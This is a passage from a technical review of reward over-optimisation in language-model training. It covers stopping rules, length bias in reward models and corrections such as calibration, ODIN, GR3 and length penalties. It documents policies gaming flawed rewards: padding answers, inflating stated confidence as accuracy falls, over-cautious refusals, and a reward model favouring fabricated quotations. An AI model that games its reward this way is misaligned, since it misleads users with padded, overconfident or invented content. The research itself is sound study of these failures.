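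Stopping training at any decline also means sometimes stopping for a false alarm. If each of five independent benchmarks has a 5% chance of a misleading drop, about 23% of evaluations will show at least one. Requiring a drop to persist at the next checkpoint avoids most of these false alarms but takes some extra training.

### When to stop

The proxy reward may keep rising throughout the gold reward's decline, and the length curve may flatten before or after the gold reward peaks, so a stopping rule should depend on something else. *EvalStop* (2026), a study of platforms where many users' training jobs share the same hardware, compared several rules. Ending every run at a fixed point saved the most computing time but stopped 64.5% of the healthy runs. Stopping when the training loss levelled off caught only 38.3% of the over-optimised runs and ended 24.7% of the healthy ones, because the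 loss levelled off at a similar point in both.

A rule based on an independent evaluation stopped only 1.5% of the healthy runs, and 98.3% of the runs it stopped were over-optimised. It also reduced wasted computing by 21.8% compared with not stopping early. These results strongly support using an outside signal, provided that the signal tracks quality. An evaluator that shares the reward model's bias towards longer answers would let a run continue while the answers filled with padding.

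Miao and colleagues used their measure of how far responses lie from the starting model's to decide when to stop training. On Llama2-7B, a policy trained on an ordinary reward model and stopped this way had higher win rates than one trained to the end or one trained with a KL penalty. GPT-4 judged the responses, so the win rates have the usual weakness of model-judged comparisons, but the stopping rule doesn't require a judge. The measure detects unusual responses, which aren't necessarily bad.

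A developer can save checkpoints during the run and choose among them afterwards, but the highest rating among many checkpoints is partly due to luck. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each win rate has an independent standard error of 2 points, the best will appear about 3 points better than it is, on average. The developer should confirm the choice on new prompts and prefer the earlier checkpoint when two are close.

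Instead of stopping for good, developers can collect new comparisons and continue training. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare responses from their latest policies, then added the comparisons to the training data and retrained the reward model. In a controlled test with datasets of equal size, crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy whose reward model was trained on a mix of old and new comparisons. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that dividing the same total distance $d$ among $k$ rounds adds $\beta d \log k$ to the gold reward, if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round.

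In the invented example, three rounds would more than double the gain at the peak, which is probably too optimistic. In simulations with a gold reward model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that over-optimisation diminished with each round, but the improvement began to level off after three. Restarting from the original policy each round was the most robust choice. New comparisons can teach a reward model that the policy's answers have become too long, but only if the labellers think so.

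A model may still get worse after its score has levelled off if the developer rescales the advantages in each batch, as Kutalev and Markoff do. Rescaling makes advantages of ±0.01 produce updates as large as advantages of ±1, even though the remaining differences between responses are mostly noise. Kutalev and Markoff recommend stopping the run or lowering the learning rate once the score has risen substantially and the model's other abilities are still intact.

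## Reducing the reward for length, and what the policy exploits instead

Developers who find that length accounts for too much of a score gain can correct the reward model, or they can keep it and limit length while training the policy. Neither will help much if the reward isn't causing the longer answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical notes on reinforcement learning runs, traces one case in which answers kept getting longer to how the loss was averaged over tokens, and recommends changing the averaging instead of the reward.

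### Correcting the reward model

If longer responses win too often in the comparison data, one remedy is to change the data. Discarding pairs until length no longer predicts the winner can greatly reduce accuracy, as Singhal and colleagues found on WebGPT. Kim, Oh and Lee instead add pairs, some with similar content but different lengths and others with similar lengths but different content. This requires a language model to change a text's length without changing its content, which is hard to do cleanly.

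*ODIN* (2024) keeps the original comparisons and gives the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for length:

$$r(x,y) = r_Q(x,y) + r_L(x,y).$$

Training makes the sum of $r_L$ and $r_Q$ predict the labellers' choices, while pushing $r_L$ to correlate with length and $r_Q$ to be uncorrelated with it. The developer then discards $r_L$ and trains the policy on $r_Q$ alone. This removed the correlation between reward and length, and the resulting policies were better than ordinary ones at the same response length.

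Reducing the reward for length may also remove some reward that was deserved. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu and colleagues, 2025), which Lamparth and colleagues cite, retested balanced data and the two-output design. Both methods lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer response.

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct the scores of a finished reward model without retraining it. They assume that each score is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length $\ell$:

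$$r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b(\ell).$$

The developer scores a large set of responses and estimates $b$ by locally weighted regression. For each length, this fits a line through the scores of the responses closest to that length and takes the line's value there. Joining these values gives a smooth curve $\hat b(\ell)$, and the corrected score is

$$\hat r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \gamma\,\hat b(\ell),$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction and is 1 by default. After a full correction, responses of every length have about the same average score. The method assumes that true quality does not depend on length, so where longer answers really are better, it removes that part of the score too.

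### Correlations across prompts and within them

Lamparth and colleagues tested this calibration on the five reward models that Fein and colleagues had examined. A small Llama model wrote 64 responses to each prompt. The researchers fitted the curve on one set of prompts and tested it on another. When they pooled the responses to all the AlpacaEval prompts, the average absolute correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037, so the bias seemed to be gone. The correlations among responses to the same prompt differed from this pooled result.

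| Reward model | AlpacaEval, before | AlpacaEval, calibrated | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.297 | +0.015 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | +0.030 | +0.146 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.022 | +0.112 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | −0.005 | +0.134 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | −0.024 | +0.074 |

Calibration worked for DeBERTa, which had the strongest length bias within prompts. But the average size of the within-prompt correlation with length across the five models rose from 0.103 to 0.116 on AlpacaEval and from 0.076 to 0.096 on GSM8K.

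The pooled covariance between length and score has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\ell, r) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}(\ell, r \mid x)\big] + \mathrm{Cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid x],\, \mathbb{E}[r \mid x]\big).$$

The first term is the average covariance within prompts. The second is positive if prompts with longer answers also have higher average scores. Policy training responds only to differences between answers to the same prompt, so only the first term affects it. Calibration brings the sum close to zero, but it can do so by making the two terms cancel.

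Suppose the score rises by 0.002 points per token within prompts and by 0.010 points per token between prompts, and half of the variance in length is within prompts and half between them. The pooled slope is then 0.006. Subtracting 0.006 points per token from the score brings the pooled correlation with length to zero, but it leaves a slope of +0.004 between prompts and turns the within-prompt reward of 0.002 points per token into a penalty of 0.004.

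This would explain why the calibrated correlations are mostly negative on AlpacaEval and all positive on GSM8K. Open-ended prompts that call for long answers may also tend to get higher scores, so calibration subtracts too much. In mathematics, harder problems often get longer answers, but more of those answers are wrong, so scores are lower. The pooled slope then understates the reward for length within a problem, and subtracting it can leave or even create a preference for longer solutions. Fitting the curve to each response's difference from its prompt's average length and score would avoid both errors.

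Calibration had a modest effect on the answers. Lamparth and colleagues used each reward model, with and without calibration, to pick the best of the 64 responses. The calibrated models' picks had length-controlled win rates between 48.2% and 51.2% against the uncorrected models' picks, and the rate was significantly below 50% for two of the five models. On GSM8K, the accuracy of AllenAI-Llama-8B's picks fell from 71.5% to 67.9%, while accuracy for the other four models changed by less than a percentage point.

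They also tested a correction by Fein and colleagues, which uses the reward model's internal representation $h$ of each response. The average difference between the representations of long and short responses to the same prompt gives a direction $v$, scaled to length one, and the correction removes that direction:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v.$$

This correction compares responses to the same prompt, so it targets the relevant quantity, the within-prompt correlation between reward and length. On AlpacaEval it moved that correlation towards zero for all five reward models. For four of them, the responses chosen with the correction beat those chosen without it, with win rates from 51.5% to 54.4%. The win rate was only 46.2% for AllenAI-Llama-8B, which had favoured shorter responses before the correction.

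The pooled correlation can move in the opposite direction. Fein and colleagues found that correcting one reward model raised its overall rank correlation with length from 0.37 to 0.44. A developer who looked only at pooled figures would prefer Huang and colleagues' correction, although Fein and colleagues' did more to remove the bias that affects training. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports that the best of several debiased reward models still had a correlation of 0.468 with length on the RM-Bench benchmark. This result is hard to interpret because differences between prompts may account for much of the correlation.

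### Limiting length during policy training

In 2023, Singhal and colleagues tried several simple interventions on Llama-7B, including raising the KL coefficient, penalizing length and dropping long samples, but none worked on all three datasets.

A higher KL coefficient limits all changes to the policy, not only changes in length. On WebGPT, it kept answers much shorter but also removed most of the gain in reward score. *What Broke & Why* recommends a coefficient of at least 0.005 to keep the policy from drifting into repetitive text. The right value depends on the scale of the reward scores, so this figure is at best a starting point.

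Dropping long samples means leaving every response above a length cut-off out of the update. The policy gets no reward for these responses, but it doesn't learn to avoid them either, and below the cut-off a longer response can still earn more than a shorter one.

A length penalty subtracts a fixed amount per token, making the reward $r - \lambda\ell$. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* includes a PPO baseline with $\lambda = 0.001$, which takes 0.1 points off the score for every 100 tokens. Depending on the reward model, that could outweigh differences in quality or be negligible. Miao and colleagues tried a fixed penalty on three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the policies' win rates still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was over-cautious refusals. Miao and colleagues did not count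 refusals with and without the penalty, so the examples don't show whether it made them more common.

Li and colleagues found that subtracting a length term from the reward lowered the task reward at every strength they tried, because the policy rapidly shortened its answers even when this hurt its performance on the task. Their method, group relative reward rescaling (GR3), instead divides the reward by a length term.

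In their chat runs, the policy writes eight responses to a prompt and the reward model scores each one. The method subtracts the score of a reference response and passes the difference through the S-shaped function $\sigma$, which gives a reward $R_i$ between 0 and 1. It then scales this reward down according to the response's length $\ell_i$ relative to the group's average length $\bar\ell$:

$$\hat R_i = \frac{R_i}{1 + \alpha\,\ell_i/\bar\ell}.$$

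GRPO calculates its advantages from the rescaled rewards. Since $\bar\ell$ is the average length for the same prompt, a long answer is penalized less when all the answers are long. The researchers chose the largest $\alpha$ for which a response with the best reward in its group and average length almost never has a negative advantage. They used $\alpha = 0.33$ for mathematics but only 0.00133 for chat.

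| Model and benchmark | Before training | Ordinary GRPO | GR3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Arena-Hard-Auto | 66.6 (1,139 tokens) | 85.8 (2,374) | 85.9 (1,377) |
| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval | 40.1 (737) | 33.9 (1,993) | 44.1 (859) |
| Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard-Auto | 77.2 (1,171) | 90.6 (2,343) | 92.8 (1,178) |
| Qwen3-8B, AlpacaEval | 50.2 (778) | 53.5 (1,670) | 55.8 (765) |

GR3 matched or beat ordinary GRPO on both benchmarks without doubling the length of the answers.

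Even such a small $\alpha$ can affect length once the policy's answers score well above the reference. Going from the average length to twice the average lowers a response's reward by at most about 0.0013. Early in training, when the answers score about as well as the reference, one extra point from the reward model can raise $R_i$ from 0.50 to 0.73, so the length penalty is negligible. Once the answers beat the reference by seven points, one more point adds only 0.0006, so doubling the length to gain that point can lower the total reward. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so even these small differences can produce full-sized updates. This probably explains why the answers first grew longer and then shortened.

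Li and colleagues explain the method's success differently. They argue that multiplying by the reward makes the length signal weak when rewards are low and strong when they are high. But if all eight responses earn the same reward, GRPO's normalisation cancels that reward, and the length signal is as strong at 0.1 as at 0.9. The signal's strength depends on how much the rewards in a group differ relative to the length penalty.

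*Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* tested GR3 with the same reward model and found a larger loss of quality. At $\alpha = 0.3$, answers from Qwen3-4B were 33% shorter than without length control, but only 75.5% of the quality gain remained. This setting is much harsher, with $\alpha$ 225 times as large as in the original chat runs. The test also measured scores against the median of each group, so the rewards did not all approach 1 as training went on. Given these differences, the result doesn't contradict the table above, but it casts doubt on the rule for choosing $\alpha$, because even $\alpha = 0.6$ met the 99.9% criterion when only 45% of the gain remained.

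With a large $\alpha$, the penalty can reverse the ranking of two answers. Suppose one has a reward of 0.60 and is 1.5 times the average length, while the other has a reward of 0.50 and is half the average length. At $\alpha = 0.3$, the rescaled rewards are 0.41 and 0.43, so the policy learns to prefer the worse answer. In the rollouts with a learned reward model, rescaling flipped the sign of the advantage for about 5% of responses. Setting those advantages to zero raised the share of the gain retained from 75.5% to 86.8%, with answers of about the same length.

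The alternative in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* calculates advantages from quality alone and then adds a bonus:

$$\tilde A_i = A_i + \lambda_g\,h_i.$$

The factor $h_i$ lies between 0 and 1 and is positive only for responses that are above average in quality and shorter than the average length of such responses. The strength $\lambda_g$ is smaller when the good responses clearly differ in quality. Bad answers therefore never gain from being short, and good answers keep their positive advantage even when they are long. At a moderate strength, Qwen3-4B scored 53.1 on creative writing, compared with 48.2 without length control, and its answers were 27% shorter.

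Some of the harm in these runs was unrelated to length control. Ordinary training lowered scores on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, from 29.2 to 26.9 for Qwen3-4B and from 53.0 to 40.1 for GLM-4.7-Flash. Qwen3-4B's score rose to 33.1 when the training reward came from a language model scoring answers against written criteria, so the reward model was the likely cause of the decline.

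### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues use the term bias substitution for what happens when correcting one bias makes the policy exploit another. To test for it, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Their reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, was the one that Li and colleagues used. They subtracted a fixed penalty from its score:

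$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{\ell}{100}.$$

Four policies were trained with different random seeds at each of three length-penalty strengths, $\lambda = 0$, 4 and 8. At the highest setting, an extra 100 tokens lowered the reward by eight points. Each policy generated four responses per prompt, with a limit of 256 tokens per response.

The researchers then measured accuracy on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 1,000 open-ended trivia questions from TriviaQA. On TriviaQA, the model also had to state how likely its answer was to be correct. They measured sycophancy by how often the model abandoned a correct answer when the user questioned it.

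| Measure | Before training | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Correct answers abandoned | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

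The penalty shortened responses and left MMLU accuracy unchanged. But at $\lambda = 8$, TriviaQA accuracy was 15 percentage points lower than without the penalty, while stated confidence was 4 points higher. Confidence also became less useful for telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The probability that a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher stated confidence than an incorrect one fell from 0.72 to 0.65. Training without the penalty caused none of these problems, so the penalty was responsible. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

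The direction of the effect is clear at $\lambda = 8$, but its size is uncertain, as the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy runs from 0.29 to 0.52. At $\lambda = 4$, most of the changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

The researchers interpret the result as optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence. They cite some supporting evidence from earlier work, which found that reward models give higher scores to answers that state more confidence and can score a hedged correct answer below a confident wrong one. A length penalty also discourages hedging directly, because qualifications add length.

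The experiment doesn't establish this mechanism, however. A penalty of $\lambda/100$ points per token changes the average of any feature $g$ by approximately

$$-\,t\,\frac{\lambda}{100}\,\mathrm{Cov}(g, \ell),$$

whether or not the reward model favours that feature. If unsure answers tend to be longer, penalising length will raise confidence even under a reward model that ignores confidence. Stated confidence also did not rise in the unpenalised runs, as one might expect if the reward model strongly favoured it. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this directly. They suggest checking whether the score rises with stated confidence among responses of the same length to the same prompt.

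Overconfidence, measured as the gap between average confidence and accuracy, grew from 0.24 to 0.43, and about four fifths of that increase came from lower accuracy. It is unclear why accuracy fell so far. The TriviaQA test asks only for a best guess and a probability, so there was little explanation to cut. The researchers did not count refusals or abstentions, but think these are unlikely to explain the drop. This serious loss in accuracy did not appear in the length curve or the MMLU scores.

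### Why tests on fixed responses miss the problem

Reward-model benchmarks use a fixed set of prompts and responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on such a set can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every response.

Their proof uses three features, which one can think of as length, confidence and quality. Each has a standard deviation of one among the starting model's responses. The reward model's score is the sum of all three, but only quality matters. The correction removes length from the sum. Under the ideal policy, this changes the average of any other feature by $-t$ times its covariance with length among the starting model's responses. Four starting models can then give four outcomes (the 0.1 in the third row could be any small positive number):

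| Covariance of length with confidence | Covariance of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | $+0.5t$ | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | $-0.5t$ | $+0.5t$ | Better quality, but confidence shifts |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | $-0.5t$ | $-0.1t$ | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | $-0.5t$ | Overcorrection |

All four cases use the same reward model, correction and test set, so every score computed on the test set is the same. The outcomes differ only because the starting models write differently. Measuring both quality and the other features in the trained policies' responses does show the difference between the cases.

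This table's definition of substitution includes any shift in an irrelevant feature, so the fall in confidence in the third row qualifies, although less unwarranted confidence might be welcome. For confidence to rise, as it did in the experiment, it would have to be negatively correlated with length. The proof shows only that such failures can occur, not how common they are. It doesn't apply if the test set consists of the starting model's own responses and the KL coefficient is known, because reweighting the responses by $e^{r/\beta}$ then predicts the outcome. That prediction becomes unreliable when training favours responses that the starting model rarely writes.

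In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), which Lamparth and colleagues cite, Park, Rafailov and colleagues found that the reward implied by a DPO policy correlated only weakly with length on the original preference data but substantially on the policy's own responses. Even with a length penalty in the objective, length explained 19% to 37% of the variance in this reward on the policy's responses in 11 of 12 settings.

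Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published methods for reducing biases in preference learning. None had enough evidence to show that it removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere. With five methods, true quality fell in at least one setting, and for two of these the evidence came from the survey team's own retests. Another 12 improved the trained policy by some measure of quality, but no one had measured the other features that might have shifted. For the remaining 13, no one had measured the trained policy's true quality. No one had measured the trained policy's confidence for any of the 30.

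This standard is demanding because, as the researchers accept, even a careful study can rule out substitution only among the features it tracks. The survey therefore shows that the successes of the 30 methods are less certain than they look, not that the methods failed.

### Comparing the penalty with group-relative rescaling

Li and colleagues held length steady and reported better answers, while Lamparth and colleagues found that answers got worse when they shortened them. Both groups trained with GRPO against the same reward model, but their experiments differed in most other ways.

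| | Fixed penalty, $\lambda = 8$ | GR3 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B |
| Cost of extra length | 8 points per 100 tokens | Depends on the group's average length |
| Token limit in training | 256 | 4,096 |
| Responses per prompt | 4 | 8 |
| Average length before and after | 192, 170 | 1,171, 1,178 |
| Measured after training | General knowledge, trivia, confidence, sycophancy | Two chat benchmarks |

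One likely explanation is that the methods reduced length by different amounts. GR3 ended close to the starting model's length, whereas the fixed penalty at $\lambda = 8$ ended 11% below it. A fixed penalty at $\lambda = 4$ is a closer match to GR3, with 188 tokens compared with 192 before training, and its losses were small and uncertain. Removing the padding that training adds may be fairly safe, but cutting below the original length removes useful content or changes how the model answers.

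The form of the penalty may also matter. A fixed penalty per token is the same whether a prompt needs a sentence or a paragraph, while GR3 compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt. The larger model may also have been better at shortening its answers without losing content. The two experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

The results may not conflict, because the studies measured different things. Li and colleagues did not report stated confidence or factual accuracy for their chat models. Their policy could have become more overconfident while winning more comparisons, since judges may like confident answers. Conversely, the penalised Llama model might have done well on a chat benchmark despite its trivia score. There is some reason for concern about the reward model both studies used. Lamparth and colleagues cite an independent audit in which it gave higher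 scores to invented supporting details and a fabricated quotation from a named official, though another language model judged both worse.

To settle the question, someone would have to train the same starting model with both methods, match the final response lengths, and run both sets of tests on every policy.

### Checks after a length intervention

The most useful comparison is between two policies trained from the same starting model, one with the intervention and one without. Comparing only with the starting model can mislead, as the IFBench results show. If a full run is too expensive, Lamparth and colleagues suggest doing a short one or using the corrected reward model to select the best of several responses. They also recommend testing at least two starting models from different families, because the same correction can help one and harm another.

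The developer should calculate the correlation between length and reward within each prompt, using responses from both the starting model and the trained policy. A correlation near zero on the starting model's responses may not stay near zero once training changes how long responses are. If it turns clearly negative, the length correction has gone too far.

The panel of features should cover both policies. A length penalty tends to increase features that accompany short answers, so the starting model's responses can indicate which features are most likely to change. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. After adjusting for the model and the prompt, responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty could therefore make such endorsements more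 common, although the sycophancy test in their training experiment showed no clear change.

Accuracy needs testing on open-ended questions, because the multiple-choice test did not detect the loss. The tests should also include prompts that call for long answers, where removing the reward for length does the most damage. Running several random seeds is worth the extra compute, because with an interval as wide as 0.29 to 0.52, a single run could have shown either a small loss or a collapse.

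Correcting a reward model can also change the spread of its scores. If the spread halves, an unchanged KL coefficient restrains the policy twice as strongly relative to the reward, and answers may stay short because the policy has learned less. Comparing the standard deviation of the scores on a fixed set of responses before and after the correction shows whether the spread has changed. A change in spread matters less under GRPO when the algorithm divides each group's scores by their standard deviation.

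If quality has fallen, the developer can repeat the run with several weaker corrections. If quality improves with one of them, the original correction was too strong. If quality falls at every strength, the part of the reward that the correction removes was probably tracking something useful.
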